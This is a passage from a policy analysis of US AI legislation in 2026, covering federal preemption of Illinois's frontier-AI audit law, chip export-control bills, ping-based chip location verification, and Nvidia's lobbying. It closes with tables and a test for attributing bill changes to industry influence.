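Section 9 covers third-party auditing, including audits of whether a developer follows its own framework. Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in that area. Having to hire an auditor is plainly a substantive obligation. The exceptions cover general laws, rules on users of AI, child protection and the state's own purchases. None of them applies to Illinois's audit requirement, so the state could no longer enforce it.

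The sponsors meant the clause to block existing state laws as well as future ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, and the ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if it spares those already in force. But the word "new" is badly chosen, and Illinois might argue that its obligation is not "new" because the state enacted it a year before Congress acted. A court could accept that reading, which would leave existing state laws in place and block only future ones.

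The federal bill would replace the lost audit with one in very similar words, but only from 1 July 2028, six months later than in Illinois. Other duties could lapse for up to a year, because Section 9 would preempt state rules as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. For up to six months, a company whose model's weights had been stolen might have no duty to tell any safety regulator, state or federal. It would still have to warn the police within 24 hours of discovering an incident that put lives at imminent risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model. A clause delaying preemption until the federal duties begin would fix this, and a company that only wanted to avoid complying with two sets of rules would seem to have little reason to object.

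Under the November outline, Illinois's law would remain in force where it is more protective than the federal rules. Which is more protective depends on the company. The table is based on the assumption that the outline keeps the July bill's audits and thresholds.

| Developer | Illinois's law | Section 9(b) as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion revenue a year, $30 billion spent on AI over three years | Yearly compliance audit | Illinois audit void; federal yearly audit and assessments at least every six months | Illinois audit probably gives way |
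| $2 billion revenue a year, $3 billion spent | Yearly compliance audit | Illinois audit void; federal yearly audit | Close call, since the two audits are nearly identical |
| $700 million revenue a year, $600 million spent | Yearly compliance audit | Illinois audit void; no federal audit | Illinois audit stands |

The company in the last row has trained a frontier model and earns enough for Illinois to audit it, but it has spent too little to count as a large developer under the federal bill. The ceiling in Section 9(b) would remove the only audit it faces.

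It also matters who compares the two laws, and how. A judge could compare the statutes as a whole or clause by clause, and might reach different answers. Illinois and the federal bill both let a developer restrict its auditor's note-taking. If Illinois banned that practice but set lower fines than Congress did, someone would have to decide whether the Illinois law was "more protective". Companies could spend years in court over such questions. Congress could avoid most of that litigation by letting a state rule stand unless it is impossible to obey both that rule and the federal one.

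A floor would also let states improve their laws. Illinois could start choosing and paying the auditors itself, which would remove the main conflict of interest in its system. Section 9(b) as introduced would void that reform.

The bill also bars states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any "AI model", but its own reporting duty covers only frontier models. A company that lost control of a small model specialised in biology would therefore have no federal duty to report the incident, and no state could require it to. The floor in Trahan's outline would presumably let states require such reports, though this depends on the final wording.

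The new duties on recursive self-improvement would reach the research that companies guard most closely. The July bill already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, and has licensed assessors examine those risks at the largest companies. An audit specific to recursive self-improvement would also cover how much of a new model other models had built, and whether any person understood the result well enough to catch a mistake. METR published an assessment of this kind at Anthropic two weeks before Trahan's outline, so at least Anthropic would struggle to argue that outsiders can't do one.

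### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Obernolte had told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a combined package. By the end of November he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

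Trahan can probably pass a federal floor in the new House without Republican votes, but in the Senate she would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. President Trump could also veto the bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and in September Trump settled for a voluntary accord with six of them. Overriding a veto would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. John Thune, who led the Republican majority, had drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risk with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so the subject has some support in both parties. Obernolte's name on a bill is also valuable because it could attract Republican votes, and he has steadily advocated preemption.

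Even so, the industry's bargaining position has weakened. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which makes further state laws likely while Congress argues. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House called unfixable, plans to reintroduce it in 2027. He told a panel in Washington on 1 December that a three-year preemption was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The June draft limited preemption to three years, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

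Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, sat on the same panel. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" A year earlier, his association had estimated that not having preemption would cost $600 billion, so his remark was at least a change of emphasis. It may also have been a realistic response to an election that made preemption much harder to get.

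Schruers described the aim as a consistent standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. That does not rule out a federal floor, because a developer can usually meet such a standard by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, as the three existing frontier laws already allow. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress make this easier by finding the strongest state protections and matching them. States would then have less reason to add their own, and companies would get something close to a single rule without a ban on state laws. It is unclear whether the CCIA would accept federal duties that strong. Schruers said that legislators first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That is sensible advice, but following it could delay the audits for years.

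Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within twelve months. Schruers thought Congress would do something, but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

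## Chip export controls and location verification

Congress has come closer to passing laws on AI chips than on AI models. By 4 December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had voted on the final text. Chipmakers had resisted such measures for almost two years because export controls directly reduce their sales. Nvidia earned $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

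### Why count chips?

Anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it, but training a model takes thousands of chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. A handful of companies design the best chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Governments can therefore count computing power more easily than data or talent.

The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the threshold would then take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, which is about 96 days on 30,000 chips. A government that knew the location of every cluster of that size could identify nearly everyone able to train such a model in three months, but not who could run a stolen one. Better algorithms will also reduce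 the number of chips that a dangerous model requires.

Counting chips could also help countries verify the kind of joint slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed. Inspectors could count the chips in a developer's data centres and look for large undeclared clusters.

Most supporters of the chip bills in Congress argue simply that China's military should not get American chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also wants strict AI regulation, told the Senate Banking Committee that nobody she had met, whatever their view of regulation, wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* argues that chips should be tracked because China is racing to dominate AI. Even the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk,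 bases its case mainly on smuggling and American competitiveness in *The Chip Security Act*. A vote for a chip bill is therefore weak evidence that a legislator fears losing control of AI.

The two aims can also conflict. To verify an agreement with China, inspectors would need to count the chips in China too, and chips that identify themselves would make that easier. Export controls are meant to keep those chips out of China. If the controls lead Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips that don't respond to an American server, an agreement will be harder to verify. The Chip Security Act concerns only American exports and does not provide for international inspection.

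### How to locate a chip

The Chip Security Act would accept several methods of checking where an exported chip is. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of data centres, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chips themselves. The last method, known as "ping", could work as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
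2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest possible distance between itself and the chip.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from a server to a chip and back, it has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

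If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 ms, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, the large Chinese island almost 2,000 km away. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, but even then the chip could be at most 1,500 km away, because the 10 ms covers the round trip. The test is harder to use near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from it, so a server there would need a reply in well under 2 ms.

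A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Cables take detours and networks get congested, so a chip in the next building might take 30 ms to answer, but a reply that slow could also come from a chip 3,000 km away. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Using servers in several cities also helps, because each server's fastest reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

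The Center for AI Safety claims that this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That would take a round trip of roughly 0.8 ms, including the chip's signing time, so almost every data centre would need a server nearby. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was more modest, telling Reuters that timing would show which country a chip was in. He pointed out that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, knows much less than that now.

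Inspection requires no new technology. An inspector visits the data centre and compares the chips' serial numbers with the export records. Checking a random sample can be enough if a large share of the chips is missing. If 10% are missing, checking 50 gives a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing chip, but if only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 40%. An inspection also can't detect chips that are moved after the inspector leaves.

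A company can instead certify where its chips are. The Center for AI Safety says the Act would accept this from American companies and their subsidiaries if they keep secure control of the chips. This suits companies like Amazon or Microsoft when they run their own data centres abroad, but it would not help against a company that secretly resells chips.

Cryptographic attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and configuration, makes the other methods more reliable. An inspector who only counts boxes might count empty ones, and can catch this by requiring each chip to sign a random number. But attestation alone does not show where the chip is, so someone still has to measure how long the reply takes or visit the site.

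### How a smuggler might fool the system

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip in Hainan would need at least 13 ms to answer a server in Singapore, even by a direct radio link. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

If the server judged location by internet address, a smuggler could make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia by relaying its messages through a computer there. The relay doesn't help with a timed test, because the random number still has to travel to the chip in China and back. It would work only if the smuggler copied the chip's secret key to the computer in Malaysia, which could then answer by itself. The system's security therefore depends on how well that key and the servers that keep the time are protected.

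It would often be easier to unplug the chip from the internet. A chip's failure to respond is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since chips break and some secure data centres have no outside connection, so someone would have to follow up with an inspection. In a letter supporting the Act, Senator Tom Cotton's office concedes that "no tool is foolproof". Fist's argument still holds, because investigators who can set aside the chips that respond normally have fewer left to check.

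Location tracking cannot prevent Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, and location tracking will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Only a rule about who the customers are can address this.

### Back doors, kill switches and privacy

In August 2025, Nvidia argued against building government controls into chips under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely. Nvidia reasoned that hackers and hostile governments would look for these features, and that one flaw could expose every chip that contained it. This is a good argument, because hospitals, banks and power companies all use Nvidia's chips, and a working kill switch would be an attractive target for a cyberattack.

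A chip can sign a random number for location verification without revealing what it is computing or giving the server a way to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety quotes a remark in which Nvidia accepted that user-controlled software features "are not hardware backdoors".

The clause the Center quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. It does not ban such mechanisms, so the Center goes too far when it says that the Act forbids kill switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft with stronger wording, which would have prohibited features that disable a chip without due process and left more invasive methods for later study.

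Nvidia also had reason to fear that further controls would follow. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist and is one of the Act's sponsors, told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A government that could withdraw such a licence would have something close to a kill switch. This could be very useful for enforcing a pause on dangerous training, but it would carry the security risk that Nvidia described.

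The privacy objection is weaker. Under the Act, companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The Center notes that operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a customer is training a model. But customers can usually choose whether to share those readings with outsiders, and a legal mandate would not give them that choice about location data.

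Foreign buyers may object to chip tracking even if the data it collects is harmless. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make American AI hardware look controlled by the US government. A government that already distrusts Washington might well buy fewer American chips as a result.

### Caps and licences, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. It would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, with exemptions for close allies. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained that the administration had rushed it out without meaningful input from industry. The Trump administration was already reversing much of Biden's AI policy, and it withdrew the rule in May, just before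 companies had to comply.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, Lau and colleagues report. Huang argued that the United States was better off if the world built its AI on American technology, so American companies had to be able to compete in China.

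By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Tracking software can't prevent sales that the government has approved, and if all the approved chips had shipped, they would have supplied China with about six times as many as that year's smuggling. The chips differ in power, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

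### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, a milder restriction, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in 2025.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September expressing "serious concerns". Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. This is unusually direct evidence of a company's influence on a bill, though the White House's opposition might have been enough to defeat it on its own.

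Senators tried again on 4 December 2025 with the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, which would have made the Commerce Department stop licensing exports of the most advanced chips to China for at least 30 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). The administration approved H200 sales that month.

In 2025, Huang called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States. At a 2026 hearing, Banks told him that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang said he did not recall calling it detrimental or know its details. The $5 million may cover all of Nvidia's lobbying for the year, since the company reported spending $3.4 million on all subjects between April and September 2026.

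By then Huang had adopted much of the bill's aim. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), said that America should always have the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. That principle is less demanding than the GAIN AI Act because nobody can sue Nvidia for breaking it.

### "Potentially infeasible"

Foster and seven other members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Nvidia had already claimed publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters. Huang also said that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported.

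The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' association, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could damage the world's trust in American chips. The SIA also joined CCIA, TechNet and other associations in a letter, published by Punchbowl News, asking legislators to have NIST, the government's standards institute, evaluate the technology before they required anything.

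Foster gave a very different account of Nvidia's view in November. He said its representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia belongs to the SIA.

Foster is trying to pass his own bill, and he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. The company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia's other statements support his claim, which would be weak on his word alone. The Center for AI Safety quotes the company as saying that software for verifying location was "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips in data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in.

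Both statements could still be true. Engineers can be sure that something will work without having tested it on a million chips whose owners are trying to evade it, so "untested" was fair in March. "Potentially infeasible" is much harder to defend, particularly because the Act would also accept inspections and certificates, which require nothing on the chip. The SIA was objecting to a narrower mandate than the bill contains.

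The associations wanted tracking to be validated at global scale before Congress required it, but the Center for AI Safety points out that companies had little reason to deploy it at that scale without a requirement. It would have been better to phase the requirement in, starting with countries where smuggling is common. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that ping-based verification was the cheapest available method, a finding that weakens the complaint about cost.

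Six companies supported the Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, because the government could approve a sale to a risky region if it knew the chips would stay there.

### Anthropic and the cloud companies

Anthropic has consistently asked for stricter controls. In its March 2025 filing to the White House, it asked the government to also restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia could still sell to China then. It also hoped to promote chip controls, among other policies, through its first donation to Public First Action. This position fits Anthropic's warnings about powerful AI, but it also suits its business. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it loses no sales to the controls, and they hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek.

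Cloud companies buy chips and rent out the computing power, so their position depends on whether a rule limits their supply of chips or their customers. Microsoft wanted the Trump administration to lift the Diffusion rule's caps on friendly countries, where it was building data centres, but to keep the rule's security standards. It later publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the act. Nvidia therefore disagreed with two of its largest customers, as well as Banks, about the act.

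Google could have given Congress evidence on whether tracking chips is feasible. It already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres for security, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Tracking chips in a company's own buildings is easier than tracking a customer's chips, but Google's practice shows that the basic method works at scale.

More recently, the industry and Congress have disagreed over Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. Nvidia was one of the strongest opponents of limiting this use, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, which cites The Information. In July 2026, Nvidia told investors that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to regulate such access, could have "a material impact on our business".

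The Commerce Department issued an interim rule anyway in November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from renting chips there that they can't buy. Richard Rudometkin, whose firm sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, worried that the rule could be "vilifying an entire region", according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

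### Do export controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Opponents argue that export controls speed up the development of Chinese chips. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from domestic makers such as Huawei, which can then spend the revenue on better chips. The Center for AI Safety accepts part of this argument, writing that broad restrictions accelerate China's efforts to build its own capacity and encourage other countries to look for alternatives.

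The size of the effect depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factories. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips a year and domestic factories can make only 1 million. If Nvidia sells Chinese companies another million, the factories still sell everything they make, and China gets 2 million chips instead of 1 million. Nvidia's sales start to displace Chinese chips only when total supply approaches 3 million. Below that level, controls reduce China's computing power without giving its chipmakers many extra customers, though scarcity may let them charge more and invest the difference.

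Demand for AI chips has been very high, and China has had trouble getting the machines that make advanced ones, so manufacturing capacity has probably limited Chinese chip production more than demand has. China's government was also funding a domestic chip industry years before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Since China discouraged purchases even of a permitted chip, it will try to replace American chips whether or not Washington allows further sales.

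In October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the smuggling found so far was tiny compared with the capacity China already had. This weakens Nvidia's argument that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on the company, since further sales are unlikely to do that if China already has that much capacity.

The claim is more convincing over a decade than over two years, because steady revenue and a protected market can help a weak chipmaker catch up. It is also stronger against caps on chip sales to friendly countries, as in the Diffusion rule, than against location verification, which doesn't stop Malaysia from buying Nvidia's chips. Verification might even persuade Washington to allow larger sales there, though foreign distrust of tracking could offset some of that gain.

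The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, mainly affecting ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that supporters expect this to make it harder for China to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia could therefore gain from one of the three bills, at the equipment makers' expense.

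### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in public, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would let them show American officials which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting chips after delivery. It asked Congress to give the new remote-access rule a firm basis in law, four months after warning investors about a bill on the same subject.

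Fleet Intelligence runs a small open-source program on the customer's servers. The program can read data from the chips but can't change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence assesses location from communication delays, like those ping measures. Cryptographic attestation works only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the older H100 and H200, which smugglers can also sell.

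Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, but it gave no timetable for the neoclouds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not disclose any penalties for refusing. The announcement therefore resembles the voluntary safety commitments of 2023. It commits Nvidia to a useful practice, but Nvidia decides how strictly to enforce it and can drop it later.

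Nvidia now requires foreign customers to install tracking for the US government. This undercuts the claim that tracking might be infeasible, and makes it harder for Nvidia to object that such tracking would frighten those customers. Nvidia can still argue that its own software is safer than something a regulator designs.

### The hearing on 3 December

Lau and colleagues report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, is under investigation for suspected chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing. Beijing calls the claim about the former executive unfounded, and Huang testified that he had not believed it. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, but a person familiar with the matter said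 that investigators did not view Nvidia as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. In November 2025, by contrast, he had said that the company had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that several senators quoted that remark back to him. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

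Huang also testified that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. This is a reasonable argument for a law, because a chipmaker that tracks its products strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Nvidia can't send investigators into a foreign warehouse or prosecute a smuggler. But Huang did not endorse the Chip Security Act in his written statement, and a "partnership" could either impose a duty on Nvidia or help it avoid one.

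### Three bills in the defence package

The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill already contained all three chip bills. On 3 December, shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to include them in the final package, Eastland reports.

| Bill | What it would do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad | White House added provisions on remote access; a November draft had made the ban permanent |
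| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | No large change reported |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then apply US controls abroad | Companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a ban |

By 4 December the package had not passed, and negotiators had not released its text, though they expected to within days. President Trump had not endorsed the three bills. He could veto the package, but a defence bill has become law every year for more than half a century.

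As Eastland describes it, the AI OVERWATCH Act would mostly turn Trump's stated policy into law and make it harder for him or a successor to change course. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, and the H200 that his administration approved is a generation older. Equipment makers won a concession on servicing. One of them, ASML, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

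The White House helped Nvidia remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In 2026, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned in November, but the chip bills kept advancing. The scandal and the election both hurt the company in Congress. Warren is due to chair the Banking Committee starting in January, and Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker of the House. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that both support tougher rules. If Nvidia delayed the bills until the new Congress, it might face stricter ones.

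If the package becomes law, the Commerce Department will decide what the Chip Security Act requires in practice. "Inventory monitoring" could mean anything from a timed, signed reply from every chip to a list that the customer updates. Nvidia will presumably propose Fleet Intelligence, and the SIA can repeat its technical objections to the officials writing the rule.

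## What the cases show about industry influence

Companies and their associations asked for changes to most of the American bills on catastrophic risk, and all the main bills changed. This makes it hard to prove that industry influenced the bills, even though it is easy to allege. The table compares each bill before and after its main amendments. The earlier texts date from February 2024 for SB 1047 (June 2024 for its audit clause), July 2025 for SB 53, June 2025 for the RAISE Act, May 2026 for SB 315 and June 2026 for the federal draft. A dash marks a subject with no documented change.

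| Provision | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | Federal draft, then FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Certificate before release; later a yearly audit that could not by itself stop one | Yearly from 2030; later none | None in either text | Yearly; later with rules on who may audit, and a year's delay | Compliance and adequacy every six months; later yearly compliance, with adequacy only for the largest developers |
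| Incident report | 72 hours, despite a request for 15 days | 15 days throughout; later, stolen weights count only if someone is hurt | 72 hours throughout; later, far fewer incidents count | 72 hours | 15 days; later 72 hours |
| Liability | Perjury for false certificates; later removed, though the state could seek uncapped damages | No new liability in either text | – | Existing rights to sue kept | – |
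| Power to block | Court orders after harm or an imminent threat; later for any violation | None in either text | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; later none | None | None reported; later the Commerce Secretary |
| Penalty | Fines for any violation; later only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $10 million; later $1 million | Up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeats; later $1 million and $3 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | Fines for refusing an audit; later up to $1 million a day for not answering an assessor |
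| Preemption | Yields to federal law | None; later overrides city and county rules | Law accepts an equally strict federal rule on incidents | Yields only to federal rules about as strict | Three-year bar on state rules for AI development; later a permanent bar on three subjects |

The bills of 2024 and 2025 mostly lost duties as they advanced, while those of 2026 mostly gained them. Lobbying that steadily weakened safety bills would not by itself explain this change.

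SB 53 and the RAISE Act both kept their reporting deadlines but cut the list of events that a company has to report, so looking only at the deadlines misses some of the losses.

The next table shows where companies and associations stood. Here a dash means no reported public position.

| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois bills | Federal bills of 2026 | Chip bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
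| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for an exemption | – | Backed SB 3444, then rejected its liability shield; supported SB 315 | Asked for binding national rules | – |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged it probably worthwhile | Supported | – | Opposed SB 3444; supported SB 315 | Circulated its own draft | – |
| Google, Meta | Opposed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | Supported GAIN AI Act (Amazon in private) |
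| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | – | Opposed GAIN AI Act |
| Andreessen Horowitz, US Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | – | – | – | – | – |
| CCIA, TechNet | – | Opposed unless amended | – | Objected to SB 315's audits | – | Wanted tests before any tracking mandate |
| California Chamber of Commerce | – | Opposed unless amended | – | – | – | – |
| Chamber of Progress | – | Opposed | – | – | – | – |
| Consumer Technology Association | – | Asked for a veto | Complained about it | – | – | – |
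| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | – | – | – | Liked the June draft, except its audits | – |
| ITI | – | – | – | – | Supported the June draft | – |
| SIA | – | – | – | – | – | Objected to GAIN AI Act and Chip Security Act |

Most of the cells are blank, and a blank is hard to interpret. In listing positions on SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) cautioned that some advocates may not have had time, presumably to respond to the bill, which Wiener had rewritten days earlier. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 under their own names, then said little in public about later bills while associations objected.

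That arrangement can work well for a company because an association's letter can create the impression of industry consensus. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert who called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. By the time Illinois debated audits, TechNet and the CCIA could no longer speak for a united industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the other side.

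### A test for attributing a change

To credit a change to industry, one should show that a company or association asked for it beforehand, that the text moved in the direction requested, and that no other visible cause would have been enough. Evidence that meets all three conditions is strong. It is moderate when there is a request and a matching change but also a plausible rival cause, and weak when nobody is known to have asked for the change, however much the industry liked the result. Rival causes matter because companies often want what a governor or president already wants. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same point, that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

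The removal of audits from SB 53 is rated "moderate". Two associations objected to the audit clause before it was removed. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments in July, according to CalMatters, and the committee approved the bill with the audits by 9 votes to 0, according to Bloomberg Law, so neither is likely to have dropped the audits unprompted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also attributed the deletion to opposition concerns, and legislatures rarely state their motives so openly.

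The audits may instead have been dropped because of Newsom's office, since an objection from a governor who could veto the bill would have been enough by itself. The office may have been passing on what companies had told it, which would mean they had more influence than is apparent, but no published document shows this. The evidence that any particular AI developer caused the removal is weak, since none is known to have asked for it.

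The same rewrite removed a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, and nobody seems to have claimed responsibility for the change. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the 2 September text lists the duty, but the Legislature's summary of the 5 September text does not. Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop a similar rule from SB 1047 a year earlier, but that request is weak evidence of who changed this bill.

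Evidence that industry removed the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases is also weak. In the published letters, no one asks Hochul to delete that clause, and California's law, which she was copying, had no such ban. Industry may have had an indirect effect, because its opposition made the SB 1047 veto easier, the veto led Wiener to write a milder bill, and New York copied that bill. But each step also had other causes, so industry's indirect effect is less certain than any single step.

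Of the three cases, the GAIN AI Act offers the strongest evidence of industry influence. Nvidia and the chipmakers' association both opposed it openly, and Nvidia led the campaign that got it removed. The evidence rates at the top of "moderate" instead of "strong" only because the White House also opposed the act, but the White House was backing Nvidia's campaign, so it was hardly an independent cause. Microsoft and Amazon were on the losing side, so the outcome was not a win for the industry as a whole.

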